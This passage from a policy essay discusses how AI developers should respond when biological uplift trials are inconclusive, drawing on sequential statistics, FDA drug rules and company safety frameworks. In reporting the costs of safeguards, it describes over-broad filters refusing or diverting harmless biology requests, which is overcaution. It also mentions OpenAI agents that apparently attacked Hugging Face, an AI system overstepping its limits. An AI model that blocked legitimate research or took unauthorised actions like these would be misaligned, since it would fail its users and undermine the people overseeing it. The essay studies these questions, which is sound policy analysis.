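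Sixteen hours is two ordinary working days, so the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work roughly seven times as fast. But no submission had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of its minor variations on existing work. A team with a world-leading specialist would presumably do better, so the low scores are a fair reason to doubt that the model can replace such a specialist.

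The speed estimates are weaker evidence than a trial would give because they rest on people's guesses instead of a control arm. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably fell short of CB-2, but he complains that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have crossed it. He also doubts that the exercise would reveal a sudden jump soon enough. The same problem arose with Opus 4, for which Anthropic's benchmark scores were impossible to reach.

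### OpenAI's pause over Astra

The closest real case of a company pausing work over an unresolved threshold concerned cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was stricter as written, because it required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security.

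The pause covered only the work that lacked the required protection. OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. According to its *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

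OpenAI resumed work and released Astra even though its final finding was that the model was dangerous. It could do so because it was able to provide the missing controls within weeks. A halt over novel biological weapons might last much longer if ending it required defending model weights against state attackers.

No uplift trial decided the Astra case, which rested on a kind of evidence that biology rarely provides. Researchers can test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack simulated systems, without recruiting novices and waiting eight weeks. OpenAI had also concluded in July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A pause is easier to justify after an incident like that than after a trial with nine successes in total. Astra shows that a leading developer can stop valuable work before it knows whether a threshold has been crossed,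 but it is weak evidence that the developer would do so over an ambiguous biological result.

### Whether the default weakened because of its cost

The order of events at Anthropic suggests that it did. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out confidently that its models had passed a threshold for automating AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced that threshold, which an automated entry-level researcher would have met, with a much higher one. It gave up the rule-out standard just as the standard was becoming hard to satisfy and the next safeguards were out of reach. In its explanation, Anthropic also cited the disadvantages of acting alone.

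The consequences of crossing the threshold are a less convincing explanation of the judgment on CB-2. Once version 3.0 was in force, a finding that Mythos 5 had crossed it would not have required a halt, and Anthropic had already introduced wider filters. Anthropic would have faced bad publicity and more pressure to follow its own recommendations, but these are much less serious than a halt. The feasibility scores for a later and more capable model also support the judgment. The definition may have been generous, but Anthropic had fairly little to gain from misapplying it.

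A November decision about automated research supports the argument that milder consequences make it easier to admit that a threshold has been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot but quoting Anthropic's filings, describes the decision. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly caused in large part by automation. Its August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, which saw the private version, calculated 1.97 from the report's figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this view. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

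That announcement committed Anthropic to plans for security research, monitoring and outside review. It required a pause only if one of the competitor situations applied. If a rule had required a halt after every such finding, a company with an estimate of 1.97 would have had a very strong reason to keep it below 2. But outsiders also learn less from a finding that has such minor consequences for the company, and they could not check this one properly because Anthropic had withheld its forecasts.

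Anthropic then delayed its next model, although it had not promised to. On 30 November, it postponed pre-training, the first main stage of training, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic wanted better protection for its weights and higher standards of alignment before starting, and that no incident had prompted the decision. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* adds that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) instead describes a pause in general release, but the other two reports specify the stage of work and the dates.

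Six weeks is a substantial delay because, according to Amodei, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. The delay counts against the claim that Anthropic will no longer stop for safety now that it has dropped the pledge. However, Anthropic chose when the delay began, how long it lasted and the standard for resuming, all of which a prespecified rule would have fixed. None of the accounts connects the delay with an inconclusive result in biology.

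Both companies accepted doubt as a reason to apply safeguards they already had or could build within weeks. But at CB-2, where full protection would have required defences against states, Anthropic relied on its best estimate and added the safeguards it could. That estimate may be correct, but a rule-out standard would have required much stronger evidence. A rule for uplift trials could keep that standard at every threshold and specify separately which activity must stop when a particular safeguard is missing.

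## Requiring another trial

A rule can require more evidence before the developer either halts or continues with safeguards. That suits a trial like Active Site's, which recorded only nine successes in its primary outcome. But the developer still needs to know what it may do with the model during the second trial, and what happens if that trial is inconclusive too.

### Wald's third outcome

During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald worked on how to inspect munitions without testing more of them than necessary. He published his method, the sequential test, in 1945. In an ordinary test, the inspector fixes the sample size in advance and then accepts or rejects the batch. Wald's method has the inspector review the data after every item and decide whether to accept the batch, reject it or keep sampling.

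The test compares two specific hypotheses. After each observation, the researcher calculates a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data so far under one hypothesis divided by the probability under the other. The researcher keeps sampling while this ratio stays between two limits. For a 5% chance of each kind of error, the limits are about 19 (0.95 / 0.05) and 1/19.

Suppose novices without AI succeed at exactly 6.6%, the rate in Active Site's control arm, and the two hypotheses are that the models make no difference and that they double the rate to 13.2%. Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2 (13.2 / 6.6), and each failure multiplies it by about 0.93 (86.8 / 93.4). The 4 successes and 73 failures in the arm with the models give a ratio of about 1/13. This favours "no difference", but the ratio is still above 1/19, so the researchers would keep sampling. Six more failures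 in a row would have brought the ratio below 1/19 and ended the test.

This makes the trial look closer to a conclusion than it was, because nobody knows the control rate exactly. If the true rate were 4%, which is consistent with five successes among 76 people, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.7, which is almost no evidence either way. A real trial has to keep recruiting to both arms and use a version of the test that compares them.

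In the simplified case, Wald's method would need about 117 people on average if the models made no difference, while a fixed trial with the same error rates would need about 214. However, Wald's test has no maximum length, and an unlucky run can last much longer than the average. Laboratory participants also don't finish one at a time (Active Site's 153 volunteers all worked through the same eight weeks), so in practice researchers would look at the data after each group.

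### Why repeated looks need a correction

Suppose researchers test a harmless model at the 5% level and halt work at the first significant result. If they look at the data only once, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. But the difference between the arms rises and falls by luck as more people finish, so each extra look is another opportunity to catch it at a high point, and a later fall doesn't cancel the alarm. The chance of a false alarm is about 14% with five evenly spaced looks at the growing data, and about 19% with ten.

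Repeated testing also makes false clearances more likely. A model that exactly doubles the success rate has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial with T = 2 and a 95% interval. If the developer checks the results five times and can stop as soon as the interval falls below 2, that chance rises to about 7%. If the developer runs five separate trials and the model needs to pass only one, the chance is about 12%. A rule that simply allows another trial after each inconclusive one therefore becomes easier to pass each time.

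Group-sequential boundaries correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, which keeps the total chance of error at the intended level. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed making every look equally strict, so a trial with two looks uses roughly a 97% interval at each. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 to make the early looks very strict and the last one almost ordinary, which gives intervals of about 99.5% and 95.2% for the same two looks. The O'Brien–Fleming version seems better for uplift trials because it adds less than 1% to the maximum number of participants, compared with about 11% for Pocock's.

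The correction widens the first trial's interval. If Active Site's trial had been the first of two O'Brien–Fleming looks, the usual approximation would put the upper end of its interval at about 4.9. The trial would then not have ruled out a threefold uplift, although its unadjusted 95% interval did. A developer therefore can't decide whether a first trial is final or interim based on whether it likes the result. The rule has to set the number of looks before the first one.

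These boundaries also assume that every look tests the same effect. If the second trial uses newer models, pooling its data with the first trial's would average two different effects, so the second trial needs a full sample of its own.

### How large the second trial must be

Suppose the control arm again succeeds at 6.6%, the models truly make no difference, and the aim is an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval lies below 2. With n people in each arm and the same success rate p in both, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is √(2 × (1/p − 1) / n). The upper end of the interval lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. The estimate will itself vary, and allowing another 0.84 standard errors keeps the upper end below 2 in 80% of trials. The distance from a ratio of 1 to a ratio of 2 is ln 2, or 0.693, so

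0.693 = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error.

The standard error must therefore be about 0.2475, and its square about 0.0613. With p = 0.066, 2 × (1/p − 1) is 28.3, and dividing that by 0.0613 gives about 460 people per arm. The trial would need roughly 920 people in total, six times as many as Active Site recruited, and about 61 of them would succeed.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table repeats the calculation with the 18.8% control rate Active Site had planned for and with a true ratio of 1.32, the post-hoc estimate for the core sequence.

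| Control success rate | True risk ratio | People per arm to rule out 2 | People per arm to rule out 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 1 | 460 | 185 |
| 6.6% | 1.32 | 1,120 | 285 |
| 18.8% | 1 | 140 | 55 |
| 18.8% | 1.32 | 335 | 85 |

Making the task easier is much cheaper than recruiting more people. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials, and larger pilots to estimate the success rate, though their own trial now provides a first estimate. But a task can also be too easy. In Active Site's basic cell-growing task, 55.3% of the control arm succeeded, so no model could have doubled the rate.

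A laboratory trial with 920 people would be unusual but not absurd. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000 participants, though Active Site's trial was the largest of its kind in a physical laboratory. One site of Active Site's size would need 48 weeks of laboratory time to run six groups of 153. Six such sites could finish in eight weeks if they could all find staff.

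### The FDA's rule for diabetes drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used a default of this kind from 2008 to 2020. In 2007, a pooled analysis had linked rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, to heart attacks. Companies usually tested whether diabetes drugs lowered blood sugar, and their trials lasted three to six months, which was too short to show much about effects on the heart.

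The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance document without legal force of its own, asked companies to compare cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, between patients on the new drug and a control group. The default then depended on the upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio:

- If it was above 1.8, the company should run a large safety trial before applying for approval, unless a pooled analysis of its other trials could bring it below 1.8.
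- If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug if the overall balance of benefits and risks was favourable, but the company would generally have to run a trial after approval to show that the upper end was below 1.3.
- If it was below 1.3 and the balance was favourable, the company generally didn't need another cardiovascular trial.

This rule-out standard has two stages, with a looser bound for entering the market and a tighter one for staying there without further obligations. The stages are practical because the tighter bound requires far more data. For a drug with no effect on the heart, a 90% chance of getting below 1.8 requires about 122 cardiovascular events, while the same chance of getting below 1.3 requires about 611. Companies could also combine data from before and after approval if the two trials had similar designs.

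The FDA warned that a risk ratio estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of its confidence interval was below 1.8. It also wanted an independent committee to classify events without knowing who had received the drug. It asked companies to include older and sicker patients, so that there would be enough events for a meaningful estimate. Uplift trials similarly need participants skilled enough that some will succeed.

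When the FDA announced its replacement guidance in *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), none of the completed cardiovascular trials had found an increased risk of ischaemic events (those caused by reduced blood flow), and some had found a reduced risk. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the results led the FDA to approve Jardiance and Victoza for reducing cardiovascular deaths in people with type 2 diabetes. According to Healio (2020), the unexpected benefits changed how doctors treat the disease.

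The FDA gave these results as its reason to withdraw the 2008 guidance, but its advisers had been divided. In 2018, the FDA asked them to discuss the value of each recommendation, including the two bounds, and they voted 10 to 9 to keep requiring the trials, MDedge reports. Most also wanted changes, such as safety data on more than the heart. The replacement draft no longer required companies to "uniformly rule out a specific degree of risk", in the words of AJMC, a health-care journal.

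The trials may have found no added danger because the original worry was exaggerated, or because companies abandoned risky drugs once they knew they would have to run such trials. The published record doesn't show which explanation is right. In either case, the rule produced evidence that companies had little reason to collect on their own, and the regulator dropped the rule when the evidence no longer supported it.

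Two differences limit how far the precedent applies to AI. A patient who takes a diabetes drug gets both its benefits and its risks, whereas the victims of a biological weapon may never have used the model, so it is harder to justify tolerating an upper end of 1.8. A drug also stays the same for years, so a trial that finishes long after approval still applies to the product on sale.

### The heart-rhythm rule

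A second rule from medicine has a different default. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the part of each heartbeat in which the heart's main chambers contract and recover electrically, and a long QT interval can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The International Council for Harmonisation, in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, set out how to test for this in guideline E14, adopted in 2005. A study is "negative" only if the upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the average lengthening is below 10 milliseconds. Otherwise it is "positive", even if the best estimate is well below 10 milliseconds.

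A positive study usually leads to closer monitoring of patients' hearts in later trials, but it doesn't establish that the drug is dangerous or lead to an automatic ban. E14 therefore resembles Anthropic's version 2.2, which treated an unresolved threshold as crossed and required added protection. E14's default also takes effect immediately after an unresolved study, while later trials collect more data.

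E14 studies normally also give one group a drug known to lengthen the interval slightly, so that researchers can check whether the study could have detected a small effect. Uplift trials could do something similar by giving some participants a human expert to consult. If even they did no better than the control arm, a finding of "no uplift" would be weak evidence, because the trial would have missed the effect of real help. Adding this group would cost more, but it would address doubts that a bigger sample can't.

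### Results that arrive after the models have changed

The main objection to requiring another trial is that it takes too long. Active Site's participants worked from 26 June to 22 August 2025. They got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so they had only a few days with Opus 4.1. The co-author writing for METR counts four frontier models released during the trial. Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session, when Anthropic was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Preparation took even longer, with a team of four working on the trial for more than a year.

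According to the co-author, developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. If the second trial took as long as the first and began when the first was published, its results would appear about 16 months after the original participants started work. By then, most users would have stopped using the models it tested.

Part of this delay is avoidable, because a developer or regulator doesn't need to wait for a polished paper. Analysts with a plan written in advance could deliver the primary result soon after the last session. But the eight weeks in the laboratory are already longer than the usual gap before release. The delay is a problem mainly if work continues, because the tested model stays current during a halt.

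### Ways to shorten the delay

The METR co-author proposes running trials about twice a year, independently of any company's release schedule, or even recruiting continuously as new models appear. A permanent site would spare researchers most of the preparation. He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such a trial well, rather than money. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for AI models.

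Frequent trials of the same size would still be too small. Two groups of 153 a year would take three years to reach 920 people, and the models would change repeatedly in that time. A permanent site could reuse its control data, because the control group uses only the internet and its results don't depend on the latest model. If researchers knew the 6.6% control rate exactly, they would need about 230 people with the model instead of 920 in total. But search engines improve, and next year's volunteers may differ from this year's. Comparing new volunteers with an old control group also gives up random assignment, which researchers need to attribute the difference to the model.

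Giving each model its own arm would keep the models' effects separate. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, and the METR co-author says that adding a model is straightforward once the participants are there. Testing three models with 460 people each and one shared control arm of the same size would take 1,840 people, compared with 2,760 for three separate trials. Active Site instead gave new models to everyone in the existing arm, which kept the trial current but mixed the models' effects. However, if a shared control arm happens to do unusually well, all three models will look safer than they are.

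Paskov and colleagues list "versioned snapshots", copies of a model that stay the same throughout a study, among the solutions practitioners suggested. A snapshot makes the result easier to interpret, but the result then describes an older model. The method therefore works best if the developer also keeps the model unchanged for users, which few developers would want to do for long.

Researchers can also learn more from trials they have already run. SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis of Active Site's records appeared on 6 November 2026, more than 14 months after the last session. In it, Rodriguez and colleagues traced many failures to wrong choices made before the manual work began. Twelve of the 29 people who had chosen correctly succeeded at the manual work.

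If a newer model had put all 60 people who requested materials on the right path, and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is too high if those who chose correctly were also more careful workers, but a possible doubling is a strong reason to run a new trial rather than rely on the old one.

Researchers can also run a quick check without volunteers by putting the questions from a trial's recorded conversations to a new model and counting how often its advice is right. This can show that the trial's result is out of date. It can't produce a new risk ratio, because participants who received better advice would have asked different questions afterwards, and researchers can't tell from the old records what those participants would then have done at the bench.

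Written tests are another quick substitute, and the METR co-author wants trials to validate them so that developers can rely on the tests between trials. The 2025 trial shows why validation is needed. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, yet the arm with access to o3 and other models completed the core sequence no more often than the control arm. One trial can't establish how test scores relate to uplift, so researchers would need several, with models of clearly different ability. At two trials a year, that would take a few years.

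The tests must also keep distinguishing between models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for RAND by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that a set of harder tasks still separates the models. It also found that recent gains are concentrated in tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. The harder tasks seem the best candidates for calibration. The FDA's experience suggests some caution, though. It continued to accept blood sugar as evidence that a diabetes drug worked, but required separate evidence of heart safety because success on one measure did not establish safety on another.

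A calibrated test is therefore more useful for deciding when to run a trial than for replacing it. If a new model scores much higher than the one in the last trial, the old result can't be used to clear the new model, but it probably still applies if the scores are about the same. Permanent sites and careful use of test scores could make the delay tolerable for novice trials, but less so for trials of expert teams working on novel weapons. The METR co-author expects expert trials to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

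### What the rule still has to settle

Requiring another trial does not settle the model's status in the meantime. The METR co-author limits his proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. If a model is available only through the developer's own service, the developer can tighten the safeguards when a later trial finds a problem, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. That argument fails for published weights, or if the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away.

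A rule could use two bounds, as the FDA did. If the upper end of the first trial's interval were below 3, for example, the developer could offer the model under added safeguards while a second trial tested whether it was below 2. If it were 3 or more, the model would stay off the market until the second trial. The weights would stay private in both cases. Active Site's 2.62 would have allowed continued service, but one more success in the arm that used the models would have kept them off the market, so the exact bounds would matter a great deal. The safeguards would have to be ready before the second trial, because building good filters takes months.

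The rule also needs a deadline, or the developer can gain time by running the trial slowly. Nine months from the first result would be demanding but possible with several permanent sites, though not with a team starting from nothing. If the deadline passes without a result, the trial should count as inconclusive and the final default should apply. The rule should also specify which model the participants will use and what happens if a better one replaces it during the trial. A finding of danger should also apply to the successor, since a more capable model is unlikely to help novices less. The successor should inherit a clearance only if calibrated tests show little improvement.

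Someone has to pay for another trial, whatever the first one found. Under the FDA's rule, the drug company did. The METR co-author suggests pooled contributions from AI companies, or trials run by government AI safety institutes. Active Site's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which had a seat on the trial's advisory board and commented on the design but had no authority over it. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab could also fund or host trials. Hindustan Times reports that it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of its two aims is to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but that does not commit it to running uplift trials. Having companies pay into a fund before any trial starts would be safer than billing them only after an awkward result.

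The organisers must also set the definition of success in advance. Active Site lowered the pass mark for one task after the study had ended, because of a practical constraint in the laboratory, but before the analysts knew who had used the models. That is acceptable in research, but when a halt depends on the result, someone outside the company should have to approve any such change.

The second trial may well be inconclusive too. With 460 people per arm, it has 80% power if the model makes no difference, which leaves a one in five chance of failing to rule out a doubling. If the true ratio is 1.32, the chance of failure rises to about 57%, and a typical interval would run from 0.84 to 2.08. Whether a third trial would be worth its cost depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, but the rule has to settle this in advance, because an inconclusive result benefits the developer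 if it may carry on during each trial and opponents of the model if it must halt.

One repeat is a sensible limit. If the second trial also fails to rule out the threshold, the rule should treat the threshold as crossed and require the developer to keep the necessary safeguards in place or stop the activities for which it lacks them. The developer would then bear the consequences of the remaining doubt, but only after a properly funded opportunity to resolve it. The developer could run another trial at its own expense, under a boundary strict enough to account for the earlier attempts, but the safeguards would stay until that trial ruled out the threshold.

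## Continuing unless uplift is shown

Under the rule-in standard, a developer continues unless a trial shows that uplift has reached the threshold, T. Active Site's interval has a lower bound of 0.24, so this default would have let training and sales continue without new safeguards whether T was 2, 3 or 5.

One reason to prefer this standard is that almost any product can fail a rule-out test. Suppose two people in each arm of 20 succeed in a trial. The risk ratio is 1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 6.4, so the trial can't exclude even a fivefold uplift. A new search engine or a well-written textbook would fail the same test. Under a rule-out standard, the restrictions on a model therefore depend partly on how much its developer has spent on trials, and a harmless model from a small company could face the same restrictions as a dangerous one.

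### From the laboratory to an attack

Supporters of the rule-in standard also point out that many steps separate a laboratory task from an attack. In Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, says that a major problem for experienced groups is turning a virus into a weapon, not necessarily making it. Other scientists quoted there cautioned that chatbots alone don't make such weapons easy to produce. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and came away thinking that near-term AI may change the difficulty less than people expect. Ho and Berg note that an attacker would also need expensive facilities that are hard to acquire unnoticed, and that existing evaluations barely test whether AI helps with this. They add, however,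 that quite a lot of people already have access to them.

Other experts are more worried. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the same reporters that some AI-generated attack concepts were "remarkably creative and realistic". The Stanford microbiologist David Relman said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (September 2026) that scientists had not yet agreed on the level of risk, but that they and policymakers were unprepared for it.

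Even if the sceptics are right about the later steps, those steps reduce the absolute risk more clearly than they reduce the uplift. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work and a 1% chance of managing everything after it. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.05%. If a model doubles the first figure, the chance of an attack doubles to 0.1%. The uplift would shrink over the later steps only if the people whom the model helps in the laboratory were especially likely to fail afterwards. The need for these steps is therefore a good argument for a higher threshold, or for one that includes the absolute success rate, but a weaker argument about who should have to produce the evidence.

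The historical record is somewhat reassuring. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, concludes that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them for an attack. Dario Amodei draws the opposite conclusion, because AI could give the skills to people who already have the motive.

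The record isn't enough to decide between them. At 10,000 a year, the country would have trained about 250,000 such people in 25 years. If none of them carried out a mass-casualty attack, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 in 250,000, or 1 in 83,000. If a model gave the same ability to a million more people, that limit would allow for up to 12 attackers among them. The true number could also be zero, but people with doctorates may be less inclined to violence than those who would seek this kind of help from a chatbot.

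### Marginal risk

Much of the rule-in position relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could do without it. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use the term for the extra misuse that openly released models make possible, compared with closed models or existing technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their method in six steps: specifying the threat, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, presenting evidence of the added risk, considering how hard it would be to defend against, and stating the remaining uncertainties.

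An uplift trial provides evidence for the fourth step but little evidence about defences. Even if a model doubled novices' success at a laboratory task, better screening of orders for biological materials could make an attack less likely overall.

Kapoor and Bommasani found that, in most of the cases they examined, past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. This meant that the evidence was weak, not that the risk was low. They called for more research and warned that the risk would change as models and defences changed. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, goes further and treats marginal risk as a rule-in standard for AI law in general. He argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*).

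AI companies make a similar argument when critics publish alarming answers from their chatbots. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said such answers reflect publicly available information and do not enable real-world harm (SFist, 2026). But public information can still be hard to find or use. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is a stark difference between typing a question and receiving all the information together, and "trying and probably failing" to search for the pieces. A trial whose control group can use the internet tests whether a chatbot helps people more than the internet alone. The two large trials of mid-2025 models had different results for laboratory work and for problems on a computer.

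The choice of comparison can also hide the gradual rise that worried OpenAI when it released ChatGPT agent. If five successive models each raise novices' success rate by 20%, comparing each model with the previous one would give a ratio of 1.2 every time, even though the success rate would have risen to about 2.5 times its original level. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, avoids this.

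A fixed baseline can also lead a developer to restrict a model even when people can easily get the same help elsewhere. An anonymous biologist makes this point in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 guest post on a blog sponsored by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers. The biologist thinks that, because of Chinese models, American restrictions would delay access to the most advanced capabilities by less than a year. If that is right, the restrictions prevent much less harm than a trial comparing the model with the internet suggests, although the delay could still give governments time to improve their defences.

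In the same post, the biologist argues that all technology can be used for good or harm, so whoever wants strong regulation must show that the balance is unusually bad for this one. This is an unusually direct statement of the rule-in standard. The biologist also sees a reason to expect products to be reasonably safe, since companies generally build them to satisfy customers. Finally, the biologist argues that biology advances through slow experiments that reasoning can't replace, so dangerous abilities should appear gradually enough for governments to respond. This argument applies better to novel weapons, which require discoveries, than to novices following known methods. A gradual increase in dangerous abilities also gives governments time to respond only if someone is measuring it.

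### What the restrictions cost

The drawbacks of safeguards are easier to observe than the attacks they might prevent. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately diverted almost all of Fable 5's biology queries to an older model at launch, expecting many false positives. The August filter cut these diversions by about 85%. If it still catches everything the old one was right to catch, Anthropic would now allow about six in seven of the biology requests it diverted at launch.

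That is not a false-positive rate for all requests, because it doesn't include how many harmless ones had gone through. The news report *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* says that Anthropic did not immediately respond when asked to quantify refusals. It also says that essentially every session on the account of Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, switched to the older model at the first message, even when he had typed only "hello!". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" for launch, according to Fortune (2026).

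Other complaints concern research more directly. Sørensen (2026), in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, writes that Anthropic's limits frustrated many people doing legitimate work, including hobbyists. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, an online discussion, an anonymous user says that Claude answered questions about the virus but flagged questions about developing a vaccine. These accounts are weak evidence of how often the filters affect legitimate work, and they don't show how much research was delayed. A user diverted to another capable model still gets an answer, so the loss is the difference between the two models' answers.

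That difference could matter a great deal to professional biologists. Anthropic said that the requests it still diverted after the August update made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Researchers developing live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, so a filter can't easily separate their questions from an attacker's. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced an access programme for scientists, developed with the US government, but enrolment had not yet opened.

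Knowing more about users does not always resolve the doubt. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes researchers who had hidden their location and the purpose of their work. Anthropic closed their accounts, though it could not determine whether they meant harm. The concealment gave Anthropic a better reason to act than the subject of their questions alone.

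However, the Fable 5 case is weaker evidence about acting on doubt than it first appears. In August, Anthropic said its assessments showed that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift. If that is correct, a developer following a rule-in standard would have needed safeguards too, and many of the same biologists would have lost access. The broad filter was also partly a substitute for a longer delay. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards, which would have delayed access for programmers and other users as well. A rule about inconclusive trials should be judged by the extra burden on users when developers restrict models that have not been shown to give uplift, such as Claude Opus 4, whose filters covered a much narrower range of biology.

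In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that if the precautionary principle means avoiding anything that might cause serious harm, it rules out regulation too, because regulation can also cause serious harm. Keeping a new medicine off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. A filter on an AI model that stops an attacker might similarly delay vaccine research.

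This is a strong objection to a rule that requires stopping whenever there is doubt. But it supports comparing the harms of stopping and continuing, not continuing by default, since continuing also carries a risk. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower kind of precaution for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided the precaution is not too burdensome. A pandemic caused by a weapon would plausibly be one of those catastrophes.

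### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The rule-in position affected policy in California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. Casper and colleagues quote his view that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress from California had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

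Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in 2024 that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. An indefinite halt commits a developer to a great deal, while a narrow filter commits it to very little because the developer can remove it with an update. Someone could therefore accept this principle and still want the filter after an inconclusive result like Active Site's.

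Casper and colleagues reply that demanding evidence can prevent people from collecting it. AI companies decide what to disclose, and some harms are much harder to study than others. Microsoft, for example, never published a public report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during its 1986 launch. In the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, industries called for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues also found that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The article later acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

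The history of tobacco shows that people can ask for more evidence in bad faith, but it doesn't show that Bommasani and the others did. The camps also overlap, as Casper, Kapoor and Bommasani all co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). Casper and colleagues mainly object to using incomplete evidence as a reason to postpone rules on transparency and accountability, since those rules would help to produce the missing evidence. This is narrower than objecting to the rule-in standard, because a law could require every leading developer to fund uplift trials and publish the results, and still allow work to continue until a trial showed danger.

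### Making adequate power a condition

Such a law would depend heavily on the quality of the trials. Suppose 25 of the 77 people with the models had completed Active Site's core sequence, compared with the actual 5 of 76 in the control arm. Their success rate would have been almost five times the control arm's, with an interval from just under 2 to about 12. Because that interval extends below 2, work would have continued without new safeguards under a rule-in standard with T = 2. At the control arm's actual success rate, a trial of that size would have had only about an even chance of showing that a model with a true ratio of 5 had crossed the threshold, and roughly a one in ten chance for a true ratio of 3.

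Defenders of the rule-in standard can answer that a developer should be allowed to use it only after a trial with adequate power. The rule would then have to specify the effect that the trial must be able to detect. With T = 2, it might require an 80% chance of showing that the ratio exceeds 2 if the true ratio is 3. That would take about 1,740 people (870 in each arm) if 6.6% of the control arm succeeded, or about 490 people if 18.8% did, the rate Active Site had planned for.

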